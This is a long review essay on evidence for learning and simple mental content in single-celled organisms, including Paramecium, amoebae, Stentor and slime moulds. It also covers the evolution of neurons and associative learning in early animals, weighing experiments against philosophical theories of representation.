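When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings become warmer, and later, in the gut, it runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie found in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008) that warmth alone changes the activity of many of the same genes as a lack of oxygen does. For example, warmed bacteria turn down genes for using oxygen while they still have plenty of it. The researchers then grew *E. coli* in a vessel where a rise in temperature came before a rise in oxygen. Within a few hundred generations at most, the link between the bacteria's responses to warmth and to a lack of oxygen had weakened.

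Amir Mitchell, Gal Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, studied how *E. coli* responds to lactose and maltose. As the bacterium passes along the gut, it usually meets lactose first. Lactose partly switches on the genes for using maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for using lactose. Strains grown on lactose without maltose for about 500 generations lost the early response. The researchers found a similar one-way link in yeast, which usually meets heat before it meets damaging forms of oxygen. Mild heat helped the yeast survive later exposure to these forms of oxygen, but exposure to them first did not help it survive heat.

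Misleading cues of this kind provide a direct test of misrepresentation. If the temperature rises but the oxygen does not fall, the bacterium has detected the warmth correctly and all its chemistry is working, but it has turned down genes that it still needs. A theory on which a state is about whatever causes it cannot explain this error, because the fall in oxygen never happened and so could not have caused the state. On Papineau's analysis, the state means that oxygen will soon be scarce, since that is when the response helped earlier bacteria, and it is false if the oxygen stays.

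Philosophers who use theories based on selection normally have to guess why selection favoured a trait, but these experiments also provide some evidence. When the experimenters stopped the cue from predicting the event, selection weakened or removed the response, which suggests that the response had persisted because the cue predicted the event. This isn't conclusive, because making unneeded proteins uses energy, so selection would tend to remove a useless response regardless of why it was first favoured. The one-way links are better evidence, because they match the order of events in nature and an accidental link could just as easily have run the other way.

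Neander could accept this and still say that the state means only "warm", because the bacterium can detect only warmth. The useless response would then be bad luck, not the result of a false signal. So the experiments give strong evidence of a standard that the cell can fail to meet, but they don't settle whether the signal or the response fails.

The bacteria in these experiments changed through mutation and selection over many generations, so no single bacterium learned anything. But individual cells can also carry traces of their own past. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (June 2026) describes a study by Josiah Kratz and colleagues, who followed single *E. coli* cells as their surroundings switched between rich and poor nutrients. Cells with a history of rapid switching adapted better than cells from stable conditions. This may be a modest kind of memory,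 because a cell could behave this way simply by retaining proteins from an earlier period, which it would share with its daughter cells when it divided.

### The dispute over Gelber's *Paramecium*

Psychologists usually reserve the word "learning" for changes within one individual's life. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal starts to respond to a neutral stimulus, such as a bell, because the bell has regularly come with something that matters, such as food. For most of the twentieth century, scientists believed that single cells could not learn this way.

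Beatrice Gelber was a graduate student at Indiana University when she began training *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that feeds on bacteria. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues describe her method in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021). She dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time and coated it with bacteria on every third trial. Afterwards she dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. More cells clung to it than before training or in an untrained culture. A culture exposed only to the clean wire showed no such change.

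In 1957, another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the training had changed the water rather than the cells. He found many bacteria near where the wire had been, and *Paramecium* might have gathered there to feed. Gelber answered that she stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used bacteria at concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. She had also found that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. This counts somewhat against Jensen's explanation, because leftover food would still be there in the dark, though darkness might also affect how the cells move.

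Katz and Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment and obtained her result. But when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the response disappeared, as Jensen would have predicted. James McConnell, a psychologist sympathetic to Gelber, remarked that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze if someone had just shaken it. Gershman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stirring spreads the bacteria throughout the culture, so the cells meet food without the wire. Animals also stop responding to a cue once food is just as common without it.

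Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber's experiments "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, which seems too strong. The stirring result fits both their interpretation and Jensen's, but Jensen's is simpler. A better test would have been to move the trained cells into fresh water before inserting the wire. The reassessment does show that Gelber's critics dismissed her too easily. The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* quotes Gershman as saying that the idea of learning in single cells still "doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

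Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, later avoided the problem of leftover food by pairing a vibration from a loudspeaker with an electric shock. A shock makes *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin, but at first the vibration alone did not. After training, the cells increasingly reacted during the vibration, before the shock arrived. Cells that received the same vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no lasting increase. This comparison tested whether the shocks had simply made the cells jumpier in general. According to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, the cells kept the response for at least 24 hours, lost it when the vibration repeatedly came without a shock, and could learn it again. But other experiments with shock or heat found no learning.

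Past experiments give reasons for caution in both accepting and rejecting reports of learning in simple organisms. *Paramecium* in a narrow upright tube gets faster at escaping through the bottom, but this may not be learning by trial and error. When Hinkle and Wood tried a similar experiment with another cell, *Stentor*, the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. McConnell had reported conditioning in flatworms, which have simple brains, but *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) reports failures with both the old methods and new ones. Biologists also long rejected a 1906 report that *Stentor roeseli* tries different ways of avoiding an irritant in turn, largely because a later team had failed to reproduce it. That team had used the wrong species, and more recent work with the right one supports the original report.

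### Amoebae that move towards the wrong electrode

In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) trained amoebae and then tested them in clean surroundings. In an electric field, *Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode. It also crawls towards a short protein fragment that bacteria release, which may indicate food. The researchers set these two tendencies against each other by placing the fragment at the positive electrode. Of 180 amoebae, 53% went to the positive electrode. The researchers removed 85 of these cells, rested them for five minutes in a clean medium, and put them in a new chamber with an electric field but no fragment, where 82% still went towards the positive electrode.

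The cells might have been returning to one side of the chamber or continuing in the same direction. So the researchers reversed the field for 50 cells that had kept moving towards the anode, and 58% crossed towards the anode in its new position. The new tendency lasted 44 minutes on average among cells that lost it during the tests.

Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, repeated the training with three species and added more controls:

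| Earlier experience | Later behaviour in an electric field alone |
|---|---|
| None | 96% of 181 cells went to the cathode |
| Electric field with the fragment at the anode (only cells that had gone there) | 78% of 217 cells went to the anode |
| Electric field with the fragment at the cathode | 98% of 55 cells went to the cathode |
| The fragment without an electric field | 90% of 50 cells went to the cathode |

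In the controls, neither the fragment alone nor an electric field with the fragment at the cathode produced the change. The cells apparently had to move to the anode while the fragment was there. In The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, the biologist Ken Cheng calls this probably the best evidence of learning in single cells, because the amoebae went against their natural tendency.

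De la Fuente and colleagues themselves suggest that the treatment might trigger some cells to migrate towards the anode from then on, which could still explain the behaviour without any association with food. Half an hour of crawling that way might, for example, reverse the machinery that steers a cell in an electric field. One could test this by drawing amoebae to the anode with something unrelated to food. The researchers also say they have not done all the controls needed to call the behaviour classical Pavlovian conditioning.

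If the amoebae did learn to associate the anode with food, then they later moved toward it in error, because the food that had been there during training was gone. This error would come from each amoeba's own training rather than from a mutation or its ancestors' experience, so it would fit Dretske's idea that learning can give a state a function within one lifetime.

### Habituation in slime moulds and *Stentor*

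The evidence for habituation, a learned decline in response to something harmless, is much less controversial. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, though it can spread to cover a dish. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (2016), Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which are bitter but were harmless at the doses used. At first the slime moulds crossed these bridges slowly, along a narrow strip. After about five days, they crossed almost as readily as slime moulds on plain bridges. Those used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to detect bitter substances. After two days without the substance, they hesitated at it again.

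In another experiment, Vogel and Dussutour let slime moulds that had grown used to salt fuse with others that had never been exposed to it. After three hours, the inexperienced ones crossed a salty bridge as if they had been trained themselves. Whatever stores the memory can evidently flow from one slime mould to another. Chris Reid, who studies slime moulds, told The Transmitter that *Physarum* has not yet shown convincing signs of associative learning.

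Most of the detailed work on habituation concerns *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell about a millimetre long. It anchors itself at one end and sweeps food in at the other. A tap on its dish makes it contract into a ball, which might save it from a predator but stops it feeding. If mild taps continue, the cell stops contracting. Tang and Marshall (2018), in *Cell learning*, explain why tiredness does not account for this. For example, a habituated cell still contracts when the tap is stronger.

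The share of cells that contract falls gradually, but Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023) found that individual cells switch abruptly from a responsive state to a mostly unresponsive one.

*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Ramdas et al., 2026) reports far more data than earlier studies. A small piston tapped each dish 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. The cells then rested for one, two, three or five hours before another 60 taps. Each of the 12 conditions included 100 cells, for a total of 144,000 responses. With taps a minute apart, a typical cell took about 11 taps to drop to half its initial chance of contracting. After an hour's rest, it took 36% fewer taps, although its chance of contracting had recovered to only about 70% of the original level.

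This faster relearning suggests a second memory that outlasts the first, but it might only show that the cells had not fully recovered. One of the paper's reviewers, whose own group had seen the effect, had long suspected incomplete recovery. To test this, Ramdas and colleagues compared how fast the cells were learning in the two sessions at moments when they were equally likely to contract. If the cells had just started the second session partway down the same learning curve, the speeds would have matched. The speeds differed in all 12 conditions, which persuaded the reviewer.

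Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, looked for the chemistry behind the first memory. They treated *Stentor* with two drugs that stop cells from making new proteins. Such drugs tend to impair learning in animals, but the treated *Stentor* habituated faster. The memory therefore seems to depend on changes to proteins that the cell already has. The researchers point to calcium signals and the enzyme CaMKII, which attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) notes that human neurons use similar machinery. The reason the drugs sped up learning is less clear. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, reports the suggestion that the cells could divert energy from making proteins to modifying them.

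### The leaky-integrator model

A very simple mechanism can produce habituation. Imagine a leaky bucket that gains a little water with each tap, and suppose that a fuller bucket means a weaker response. Engineers call this a leaky integrator, because it adds up its inputs while gradually losing the total. Let *x* be the amount stored, and let each tap have a strength of 1. If the store loses a tenth of its contents each minute, and a tap each minute adds 0.08, then

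new *x* = 0.9 × old *x* + 0.08, and response = 1 − *x*.

The response to the first tap is 1. It falls to about 0.48 by the eleventh tap and about 0.20 by the sixtieth. If the taps stop, the store empties and the response recovers almost completely within an hour. A tap of strength 2 would still produce a response of about 1.2, so the model also accounts for the effect of a stronger tap.

One such store cannot explain the results from *Stentor*. Ramdas and colleagues found that after an hour's rest, the chance of contracting had recovered to about 70% of its original level in cells tapped every minute, but to only 33% in cells tapped every three minutes. With a single store, the cells tapped every three minutes should have been closer to normal, because more leaks out between taps and the store ends up less full. A single store also cannot explain the faster relearning, because two cells with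 the same response would have the same amount in the store and would learn at the same speed. Two or more stores in a chain, each leaking at its own rate, can account for both results.

Even this mechanism is very simple. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes small genetic circuits that would produce habituation and its opposite, sensitisation, in which a response becomes stronger. The mechanism doesn't require living material either, since a capacitor that charges with each pulse and slowly discharges through a resistor is also a leaky integrator.

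One might therefore doubt that *Stentor* represents anything. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that scientists often call an internal state a representation when it merely responds to something and causes something else. To justify the word, they should explain what the state does as a representation. The equation for *x* predicts when the cell will contract, and adding that *x* means "these taps are harmless" would yield no further predictions. In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Marshall is using a model of this kind to find out what the cell is "trying" to learn (the quotation marks are his).

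However, the equation does not explain why such cells exist or specify what would count as a mistake, just as physics can describe every movement of a heart without mentioning that hearts are for pumping blood. Suppose selection favoured habituation because repeated mild disturbances were usually moving water. A *Stentor* that ignores a predator's gentle approach then fails in a way that a capacitor described by the same equation does not. On the teleosemantic view, this history of selection would be enough to give the cell's state a simple content.

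Tyler Burge would still object, because in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he reserves representation for systems that can separate a thing in the world from the stimulation it causes, as when people see a person walking away as staying the same size. What *Stentor* stores depends only on the stimulation that reaches it. The ability Burge requires is important, but it seems a better test of perception than of content in general. A creature without it could still be in a state that has the biological function of matching the facts but fails to match them. The mechanism's simplicity therefore does not rule out content, but the case for content has to rest on the mechanism's history or its role in keeping the cell alive.

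### Pairing a weak tap with a strong one

Habituation does not require a cell to connect one event with another. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a 2026 preprint in which Samuel Gershman and his colleagues report trying to teach *Stentor* to make such a connection. Every 45 seconds, they gave the cells a weak tap, which made few of them contract, and then a strong tap one second later. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells began to contract more readily at the weak tap. This response then faded as the pairs continued, perhaps because the cells were also habituating.

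Gershman concludes that single cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms". The main alternative explanation is sensitisation, since a strong tap might make a cell readier to contract at any stimulus, and each weak tap after the first came only 44 seconds after a strong one. To exclude this, the researchers would need to give other cells the same number of weak and strong taps without pairing them, as Hennessey and colleagues did with vibrations and shocks. Refractor mentions no such comparison. If unpaired cells did not show the same rise, the preprint would be strong evidence of association, because tapping leaves no food in the dish that could affect the result. Gershman also told Refractor that the earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial, a more cautious view than he took of Gelber's work in his 2021 paper.

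### Whether every cell has a mind

Some scientists conclude from results like these that all living cells have cognition. "All life is cognitive," Cheng told The Transmitter, meaning that every organism acquires, combines and uses information about the world. The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic similarly thinks that even a single cell keeps itself alive through a form of computation, which she considers the simplest kind of cognition.

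The biologist Michael Levin, of Tufts University, treats cognition as a matter of degree. In 2019 he proposed comparing agents by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium works to control the sugar level in its immediate surroundings over a short time, a dog can pursue things across a neighbourhood, and people try to influence events that will happen after they die. Levin argues that experiments should determine how much cognition scientists attribute to a system, and that they should attribute as much as helps them predict and control it. His approach applies to machines as well as cells.

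*Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who wrote the 1906 report on *Stentor*. Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, people would attribute hunger and desire to it on the same basis as they do to dogs. He was probably right, but people talk about thermostats in the same way, so such talk is weak evidence that amoebae have hunger or desire.

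The philosopher Fred Adams is a prominent critic of the wider use of "cognition". He reserves the term for states whose content explains what a creature does. He argues that the chemical signals in bacteria and plants carry information without having this kind of content, so a bacterium swims because of its chemistry and not for a reason of its own.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "cognition". If cognition is just the use of information, bacteria have it, but so does a thermostat that combines readings from two rooms, and this does not show that either has a state that could be false. Levin's criterion has a similar limitation, because describing a cell as pursuing a goal may be the best way to control it even if no state inside the cell is about the goal. Adams seems to ask too much of the simplest cases. The bacterium that prepares for an oxygen shortage that never comes has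 a state whose link with a future event explains why the response exists. This state is less than a reason but more than a signal that merely carries information. The experiments also support Fitch's claim, in his account of nano-intentionality, that a cell's response depends on its individual history, but they do not supply a standard of error for his account.

The psychologist Arthur Reber went further than Levin or Cheng and held that all cells have some form of experience. None of these experiments could confirm that. An amoeba would follow the same path towards the anode whether or not it felt anything, and it cannot report what it feels. Its learning would be evidence of experience only if we already had reason to think that such learning requires experience. Computer programs can reproduce conditioning, and no one supposes that they feel the shock.

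The experiments are also weak evidence about ancient cells. *Stentor* is not our ancestor; its lineage has been evolving for as long as ours and may have acquired the ability to habituate after the two separated. Gershman suggests that our brains may still use learning mechanisms that first evolved in single cells. The presence of CaMKII in both *Stentor* and neurons fits this idea, but both lineages could have inherited the enzyme from a cell that used it for something else, then independently begun using it for learning.

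## Fossils, genomes and living relatives: how animal minds evolved

Biologists use fossils and comparisons between living species to reconstruct when sensing, learning and nervous systems first appeared, because living cells such as *Stentor* cannot show this by themselves. If nearly all members of a group share a complicated feature, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, although lineages sometimes evolve similar features independently.

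Genes help to date the branches of the family tree because they accumulate changes over time. Suppose a gene now differs at 10% of its positions between two species, and each lineage changes about 1% of the positions every 100 million years. Both lineages have been changing, so they separated about 500 million years ago. Biologists call this method a molecular clock. Real genes change faster in some lineages than in others, so researchers calibrate the clock with fossils. A fossil of known age shows that its group had appeared by then, which sets a minimum age for the group. To set a maximum, researchers need older rocks that contain no sign of the group but would probably have preserved it if it had existed.

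| Step | Estimated date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living cells | About 4.2 billion years ago | Molecular clock |
| Cells with a nucleus | By about 1.65 billion years ago | Fossils |
| First animals | Between about 800 and 590 million years ago | Molecular clocks, which disagree |
| First neurons | Before jellyfish and humans had separate ancestors | Comparison of living animals |
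| Oldest undisputed animal bodies | 574 million years ago | Fossils |
| Oldest trails of animals with a left and a right side | About 560 to 555 million years ago | Fossil tracks |
| Compound eyes | By about 520 million years ago | Fossils |

### From the first cells to the parts of a synapse

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* gives the oldest date in the table, placing that ancestor between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago. The estimate uses genes that had duplicated before the ancestor lived. Both copies passed through the same later splits between lineages, so one fossil can calibrate the clock at two places in the tree. The ancestor was already complex, with about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and it was not the first cell. The oldest fossils that most researchers accept as signs of life are about 700 million years younger than this estimate. Westall (2025),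 in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, warns that non-living processes can affect the chemical traces researchers use to date early forms of metabolism.

Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, meaning their cells have nuclei. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, review the evidence that eukaryotes began as a partnership between two simpler cells. One was a relative of the Asgard archaea, a group of microbes that biologists discovered by sequencing DNA from the environment. The other was a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, which supply eukaryotic cells with energy. Asgard archaea have proteins distantly related to those that eukaryotes use for their internal skeleton, transport and signalling. Neurons depend on all three, since they have to carry materials along extensions many times longer than the rest of the cell.

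Most neurons communicate at synapses, junctions where one cell releases a chemical and another detects it. Choanoflagellates, the closest living single-celled relatives of animals, have no synapses but have some of the genes for them. Alié and Manuel (2010), in *The backbone of the post-synaptic density originated in a unicellular ancestor*, searched the genomes of a choanoflagellate and of an animal without nerves for relatives of the proteins on the receiving side of vertebrate synapses. They concluded that the core of this machinery already existed in a single-celled ancestor. Choanoflagellates also have relatives of proteins that neurons use to transport packets of chemicals, according to *Actomyosin organelle functions of SPIRE actin nucleators precede animal evolution*.

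These genes do not show that the ancestor had anything like a nervous system. *Alternative neural systems* points out that many of the proteins they encode do other jobs in other kinds of cell, and that no gene is found in all synapses and nowhere else.

Placozoans, tiny disc-shaped animals, suggest what an intermediate stage might have been like. They have no neurons, but cells that release peptides (short proteins) coordinate their behaviour. *Stepwise emergence of the neuronal gene expression program in early animal evolution* identifies fourteen types of these cells, which use some of the genes that build the sending side of a synapse and develop from cells that resemble the precursors of neurons. This supports the premise that no designer was needed, because natural selection could have built neurons largely from parts that already had other uses.

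### Dating the first animals

The oldest undisputed animal fossils are 574 million years old, but animals may have existed long before that. Rocks more than 635 million years old contain traces of fats that seem to come from sponges. Molecular clocks could help settle when animals first appeared, but their estimates depend heavily on the maximum age researchers choose.

Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, demonstrated this by changing the maximum and keeping the minimum ages the same:

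| Rocks assumed to be older than any animal | Their age (million years) | Resulting estimate for the first animals (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Weng'an, China | 590 | 590 |
| Kwagunt Formation, United States | 751 | 746 |
| Svanbergfjellet Formation, Svalbard | 791 | 772 |
| Bitter Springs Group, Australia | 830 | 791 |

They then tested whether the lack of clear animal fossils at Weng'an shows that animals had not yet evolved. Rocks at Kheseen in Mongolia preserve similar microfossils in a similar way, and they also contain no definite animals. But the Kheseen rocks are only 550 to 526 million years old, and animals certainly existed by then. Animals could therefore also have existed when the Weng'an rocks formed. Lole Durbin and colleagues prefer the older calibrations, which put the origin of animals at about 800 to 700 million years ago.

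Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) used younger maximum ages in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*. *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* gives their average estimate as 613 to 593 million years ago. The Mongolian fossils weaken the case for this younger range, as do the traces of fat if they really come from sponges. But the older estimates also stay close to whichever maximum the researchers assume, so it seems safest to treat the date as uncertain by as much as 200 million years.

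### Whether neurons evolved more than once

Jellyfish and sea anemones have neurons, and so do bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and humans. Their common ancestor probably had neurons too. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs called cilia, are the difficult case. They have neurons and muscles, while sponges have neither.

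For most of the twentieth century, zoologists thought that sponges were the first group to branch off from all other animals. In 2008, Casey Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes in 77 species and found that comb jellies had branched off first. If that is right, either the first animals had neurons, which sponges and placozoans then lost, or neurons evolved at least twice.

Researchers have argued about the result ever since. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, a 2023 study, compared the positions of genes on chromosomes. Sponges share certain rearrangements with jellyfish and bilaterians, but comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals keep the older pattern. Once two chromosomes fuse and their genes mix, the genes are very unlikely to separate again, so this looked like strong evidence that comb jellies branched off first. Richard Copley later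 argued that the study had greatly overstated its statistical significance. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes*, which compared species by the genes they have, supported sponges as the first branch instead.

In November 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published another analysis that favoured sponges, but the journal *Science* retracted it three months later. *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026) explains that the data included unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the measures, and that the software could not properly handle one step of the analysis. Dunn, who helped find the errors, says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

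Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains why the question is hard. The first two branches may have separated less than five million years apart, leaving time for only a few distinctive genetic changes, and about 600 million years of later changes have obscured them. Spang and Pisani consider the debate far from settled. Even if sponges branched off first, comb jellies could still have evolved their neurons separately.

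The anatomy of comb jellies provides other evidence. In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi believed that neurons were fused into a continuous network, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal believed they were separate cells. Electron microscopes later showed that Cajal was right about the animals people had studied. But Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues found a fused network in a one-day-old comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi* (*Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, 2023). They imaged the animal in very thin layers and reconstructed five neurons from the net beneath its skin. A single membrane surrounded all five, and there were no synapses between them.

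They also injected dye into one cell of a two-celled embryo. As the embryo grew, most of the dye stayed in one half of the body, but it appeared in nerve-net cells on both sides, as it would if the net were continuous. The net does have synapses with other types of cells, so Scientific American's description of the comb-jelly nervous system as lacking synapses is too broad.

In *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026) then mapped the organ that the same species uses to sense gravity. Among 1,011 cells they found three more fused neurons, each with two to five nuclei. Unlike the neurons beneath the skin, these form synapses with one another. They also synapse with the cells whose cilia support a small weight, and they seem to coordinate how those cilia beat.

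*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues that comb jellies evolved neurons independently, because they have many signalling peptides found in no other animals and lack several transmitters that jellyfish and bilaterians share. But it also suggests that their fused nerve nets are probably a later specialisation, in which case the fusion is weak evidence about the first neurons. *Hydra*, a small member of the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones, is another reason for caution. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe a net of 20 neurons in its inner layer that has no ordinary synapses, but nobody infers from this that *Hydra* evolved neurons independently of other cnidarians.

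Two separate origins of neurons therefore seem quite possible but are unproven. They would suggest that neurons are not extremely hard to evolve, though both lineages would have started with the same inherited proteins.

Jokura and Jékely also review theories of what the first neurons did. On one view, they spread electrical signals so that the cells in a sheet could contract or beat their cilia in unison. On another, they began as cells that released chemicals, and grew extensions to deliver them more widely. On either view, the first neurons may have mainly coordinated the animal's own body rather than detected things around it. Neurons and intentionality may therefore have different origins. If a bacterium can wrongly prepare for an oxygen shortage, simple content is far older than neurons.

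### What early animals left behind

Tracks are the best direct evidence of how early animals behaved. In South Australia, narrow winding trails run through thin layers of sand that settled on the sea floor about 555 million years ago. In 2020, Scott Evans and colleagues described a likely maker, *Ikaria*, which was about the size of a grain of rice and had a front and a back end. Some of the trails pass through the buried remains of larger organisms. The researchers think *Ikaria* was looking for food and could sense where the food was. Their interpretation would be more convincing if the trails reached buried remains more often than random wandering would. *Kimberella*, a larger animal of about the same age, left fans of scratches where it apparently scraped food from mats of microbes.

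Later trails look more systematic, and some wind back and forth in tight loops that cover a patch of sea floor without crossing. In 1969 David Raup and Adolf Seilacher reproduced such patterns on a computer with a few simple rules, such as staying close to the existing trail without crossing it. An animal could follow these rules by detecting its own trail when it got near, without remembering where it had been, so these tracks are weak evidence of anything like a mental map.

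They are somewhat better evidence of simple content. Turning away from an old trail helps an animal because it has already eaten the food there. On Papineau's analysis, the state that causes the turn could mean that the food is gone, and it would be false if the animal had left food there.

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago, and its earliest rocks contain burrows made by animals that repeatedly probed upwards from a central tunnel. Trilobites, which appear about 521 million years ago, already had compound eyes. *Anomalocaris*, a swimming predator that lived a few million years later, had more than 16,000 lenses in each eye. Eyes like these let animals respond to food and danger from a distance. The number of lenses shows how finely the eye divided up a scene, but not whether the animal could tell a small thing nearby from a large thing far away, the kind of ability Tyler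 Burge requires for representation.

The sudden appearance of these fossils may make minds seem to have changed faster than they did. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, estimated how fast 2,232 physical features of animals had evolved, including 299 features of the nervous system. Under three rival timescales, physical change overall was fastest around the start of the Cambrian. Features of the nervous system evolved fastest before the ecological changes that some palaeontologists call the Cambrian information revolution, in which animals came to rely much more on their senses. This suggests that many of these features existed before animals put them to their most conspicuous uses.

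### Learning in jellyfish, sea anemones and flatworms

Fossils rarely show whether an animal could learn, so researchers compare its living relatives. Until recently, cnidarians seemed unable to associate one event with another. The 2021 paper *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* mentions only one positive report, in a sea anemone, and says that later work did not replicate it. Two studies published in 2023 reported evidence that cnidarians can learn such associations.

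The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about the size of a fingernail and hunts among mangrove roots, which can tear its delicate skin. It has no brain, but it has four small sensory structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about a thousand neurons. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how the jellyfish swims faster and turns away when a root comes into view. A distant root looks paler than a near one in murky water, so the animal can use contrast to judge distance. But the amount of contrast that means a root is dangerously close depends on how murky the water is that day.

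The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) describes how Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues tested whether the jellyfish could learn this from experience. They put jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall. At first, the animals treated the stripes as distant roots and bumped into them. After seven and a half minutes, they kept about 50% further from the wall and hit it half as often.

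The researchers then removed rhopalia from the animals and showed the isolated rhopalia moving grey bars, with weak electric pulses in place of collisions. At first the rhopalia did not respond to pale bars. After training, they sent the signals that would make a whole jellyfish turn away. According to Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain*, five training sessions were enough, and the effect did not appear when the pulses and bars were presented separately. This control makes it unlikely that the pulses had simply made the rhopalia more excitable.

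*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the study, classes the result as operant conditioning, in which an animal learns an action from its outcome. That fits the jellyfish in the tank, which could avoid collisions by turning. The isolated rhopalia could not avoid anything, so their training was closer to Pavlovian conditioning. Their response seems to pass the test of misrepresentation. If the signal means that an obstacle is close, as its use in a living jellyfish suggests, it was false in the dish, where there was no obstacle.

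In the other 2023 study, Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Pedro Martinez and Simon Sprecher repeatedly paired a light with an electric shock in the starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*. The trained anemones later contracted in response to the light alone, and the control groups did not. Cnidarians, like many bilaterians, can therefore form associations. The two groups may have inherited this ability from their common ancestor or evolved it separately.

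Flatworms called planarians have small brains, which some biologists think resemble those of the earliest bilaterians. Over fifty papers between 1959 and 1971 reported conditioning in them. Zachary Kelso, Madeleine Snyder and Samuel Gershman could not reproduce it, as *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports. They began with Allan Jacobson's method from the 1960s, because it had the best controls. Twelve worms received 125 trials, each with three seconds of light and a shock during the last second. Another twelve received light and shock separately. In Jacobson's experiment, the number of responses to the light had risen by about 1.4 with each block of 25 trials. Here it did not rise at all, and the team had no more success with other methods:

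| Training | Worms trained | Change in response to the first stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| White light ending in shock (Jacobson's method) | 12 | −0.02 per block |
| Blue light ending in shock (a method published in 2026) | 42 | No significant rise over four days |
| Faint ultraviolet light ending in shock | 18 | −0.07 per block |
| White light ending in strong ultraviolet light | 12 | −0.67 per block |

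The team also tested whether people can reliably see the response. In the test of Jacobson's method, when at least one of two observers thought a worm had contracted at the light, both thought so only 22% of the time. In a different set of clips, two observers agreed on 87% of trials about whether a worm had contracted at the shock. The low agreement about the light casts some doubt on the older results, which all relied on human observers, though several laboratories had obtained them independently. To avoid this problem, the team also used software to measure changes in the worms' shape, and again found no learning.

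The researchers do not conclude that planarians cannot learn. The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn to avoid things with only 302 neurons, and a planarian has 10,000 or more. The researchers may have chosen stimuli that planarians don't readily connect, or missed some detail that earlier researchers didn't record. But until someone finds a reliable way to show that planarians learn, they are poor evidence that the first brains could form associations.

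### Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker of consciousness

Some scientists think that a richer kind of learning can show when consciousness began. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka call it unlimited associative learning, because an animal that has it can form more associations than it could ever use up in its lifetime. Such an animal can do all of the following:

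- learn about a new combination of features, such as a blue triangle, as distinct from other blue things and other triangles;
- build one association on another, so that a sound that predicts a light that predicts food becomes attractive itself;
- connect two events even if there is a gap between them;
- change how it values something it has already learned about.

The box jellyfish has shown none of these abilities. Ginsburg and Jablonka find good evidence of the whole set in most vertebrates, in some arthropods such as honeybees, and in octopuses and their relatives. They think the set first evolved in the Cambrian and helped drive the rapid spread of new kinds of animals.

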